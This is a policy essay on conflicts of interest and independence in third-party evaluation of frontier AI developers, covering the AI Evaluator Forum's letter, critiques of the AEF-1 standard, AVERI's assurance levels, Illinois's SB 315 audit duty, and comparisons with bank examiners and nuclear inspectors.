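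On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set stricter terms for outsiders who work inside a developer. The open letter had more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It asks for five things:

- Evaluators must be independent and control their own reports. No developer may own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
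- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should have a time limit and protect only such things as security, privacy and trade secrets.
- Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including a source of money that will survive an unflattering report.
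- Their access should match that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

Anthropic announced its contract with Accenture on the same day, and Accenture's other business with Anthropic seems to break the rule on commercial ties. None of OpenAI's November agreements provides the access that the last condition requires. The letter has no means of enforcement, and some of its signatories run organisations that would get the work. But many do not, and the conditions would also disqualify evaluators who wanted to combine testing with consulting.

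#### Bak-Coleman's list of gaps

After Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum's members for their industry ties, people involved with the Forum pointed to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) replied on 3 December, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, that the 19-page standard was full of loopholes and ignored what other fields had learned about conflicts of interest.

The AEF-1 checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. This leaves a gap, because someone who left the company last month, or has an offer to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples of such ties: the METR evaluator in job talks with Anthropic, a METR employee who had recently left OpenAI and worked on a report about it, and a former OpenAI consultant who contributed to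 the system card for GPT-4o and later co-wrote Transluce's evaluation of the same model.

The criticism of the checklist is right, but in the first example METR disclosed its job talks even though its answer to the checklist question was "no". AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose any relevant conflicts. A conscientious evaluator would take this to include a job offer, but a less conscientious one could answer only the checklist. Adding two questions, about recent work and possible future work, would largely close this gap.

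Another gap is that AEF-1 forbids control by the developer under test but not by its competitors. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed any shares that OpenAI held. American heart associations are stricter with the experts who write their treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. AI evaluators could adopt a similar rule, letting people with ties to a competing developer explain technical details but not write the conclusions.

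Bak-Coleman also criticises how AEF-1 treats future access, donors' stakes in AI companies, and family, friends and colleagues. In a hypothetical example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and starts an evaluator with money from a charity whose founder also invested in the company. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

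Disclosure could address the conflicts involving the sister and the donor. It can't do much about the conflict over future access, because readers already know that nearly every evaluator wants to be invited back. Only changing who decides on access would remove that conflict. The Forum is not known to have replied publicly to this second post.

### Assurance levels in "Frontier AI Auditing"

*Frontier AI Auditing* takes a broader approach than AEF-1 by tying independence to how much confidence an audit is supposed to give. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) with this paper in January 2026. It defines four AI Assurance Levels:

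| Level | What the auditor does | What it could still miss | Who audits and who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months and takes most of the company's statements on trust | Abilities that are hard to elicit, and any deliberate concealment | One organisation or small team that discloses its conflicts |
| 2, moderate | Spends months checking internal documents and interviewing staff, and repeats some of the company's tests | Problems in areas it did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | Accredited auditors with varied income and waiting periods between jobs |
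| 3, high | Monitors the company for years and may examine anything | Very sophisticated deception | Several accredited auditors, with money from someone other than the company |
| 4, very high | Verifies continuously, down to the computer chips, on the assumption that the company may cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

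The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes the top two levels as infeasible for now. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic had some features of the second level, but did not include access to the unreleased models.

The levels give readers a quick way to see what an audit can't tell them. They are less satisfactory on independence, because payment must come from someone other than the company only at the third level. A developer that met the paper's near-term goal could still choose and pay its auditor. Lower-level auditors must also rely more on what the company tells them, which arguably makes a conflict of interest more harmful at those levels.

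At every level, lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit, and auditors should keep audits separate from consulting and avoid depending on one client. Other fields often cap a single client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, and the paper accepts that AI may need a higher limit. An evaluator that worked equally for six developers would already get about 17% of its fees from each.

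In another concession, if long waiting periods would exclude too many experts, the paper would allow recent former employees to do narrow technical work under a lead auditor without such ties. It acknowledges that the lead auditor could merely sign what a conflicted subcontractor had written, but still favours requiring signatures because research on financial audits found that the requirement improved results.

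If a company refuses access without a good reason, evaluators should assume the worst about what it is withholding. Financial auditors can already do something similar. This assumption would remove much of the benefit of hiding a bad result, and evaluators could adopt it without a new law.

Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write the paper. They know the practical problems well, but their organisations could gain work if governments adopted the paper's recommendations.

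### Illinois's audit duty

Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring audits. According to MINT Research, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries. AVERI endorsed the bill.

The developer commissions the audit, so it chooses the auditor and can be expected to pay. The same arrangement failed in Gujarat. Conditions in Illinois may be better, since a false report would probably attract more attention from journalists and lawyers than a single factory's pollution figures did. But the developer would still have a reason to prefer a lenient auditor, and auditors would still have a reason to be lenient.

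An auditor who checks only compliance could also correctly pass a company that had fully followed a weak safety policy. But compliance is a narrow question that auditors can answer more consistently, so these audits are a good place to try random assignment and repeat checks. The law will also give auditors steady work. If that brings more audit firms into the field, it should ease the shortage that now makes random assignment difficult. Illinois has until 2028 to add rules for random assignment and repeat checks before companies and auditors form relationships that both would want to protect.

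### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic has likened its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, and Bak-Coleman notes that the idea borrows from the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Both comparisons correctly describe where the evaluators work, but they are misleading about what the evaluators can do.

| | Nuclear resident inspector (US) | Examiner at a national bank (US) | Embedded AI evaluator |
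|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | A nonprofit or private company |
| Basis for access | Federal regulations, which require access equal to a regular plant employee's | Federal law, which covers all of the bank's affairs and allows questions under oath | A contract with the developer |
| If the company refuses | It breaks the law | It breaks the law | The evaluator can usually report the refusal |
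| Power to stop dangerous activity | The commission can order a shutdown | The office can order the bank to stop a practice | None |
| Source of money | Mostly fees that the commission charges the industry | Fees that the office charges banks | Donations, or the developer |

Both regulators get most of their money from the companies they oversee, so industry funding doesn't by itself prevent independent inspection. The companies can't refuse to pay, choose their inspectors, or switch to a more lenient agency. Inspectors also keep their salaries if a company dislikes their report.

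An AI developer could copy some of this by contract. It could agree to unannounced visits, let an outside body choose the evaluators and commit to several years of payments. But it could decline to renew the contract, and it could be fined for giving an evaluator less than it had promised only if the contract or a law allowed it.

Legal powers don't guarantee that problems get fixed either. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had found serious weaknesses in its risk management and had the authority to insist on changes. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix the weaknesses quickly. An embedded AI evaluator who found an equally serious problem could tell the board or the public, but could not make anyone act.
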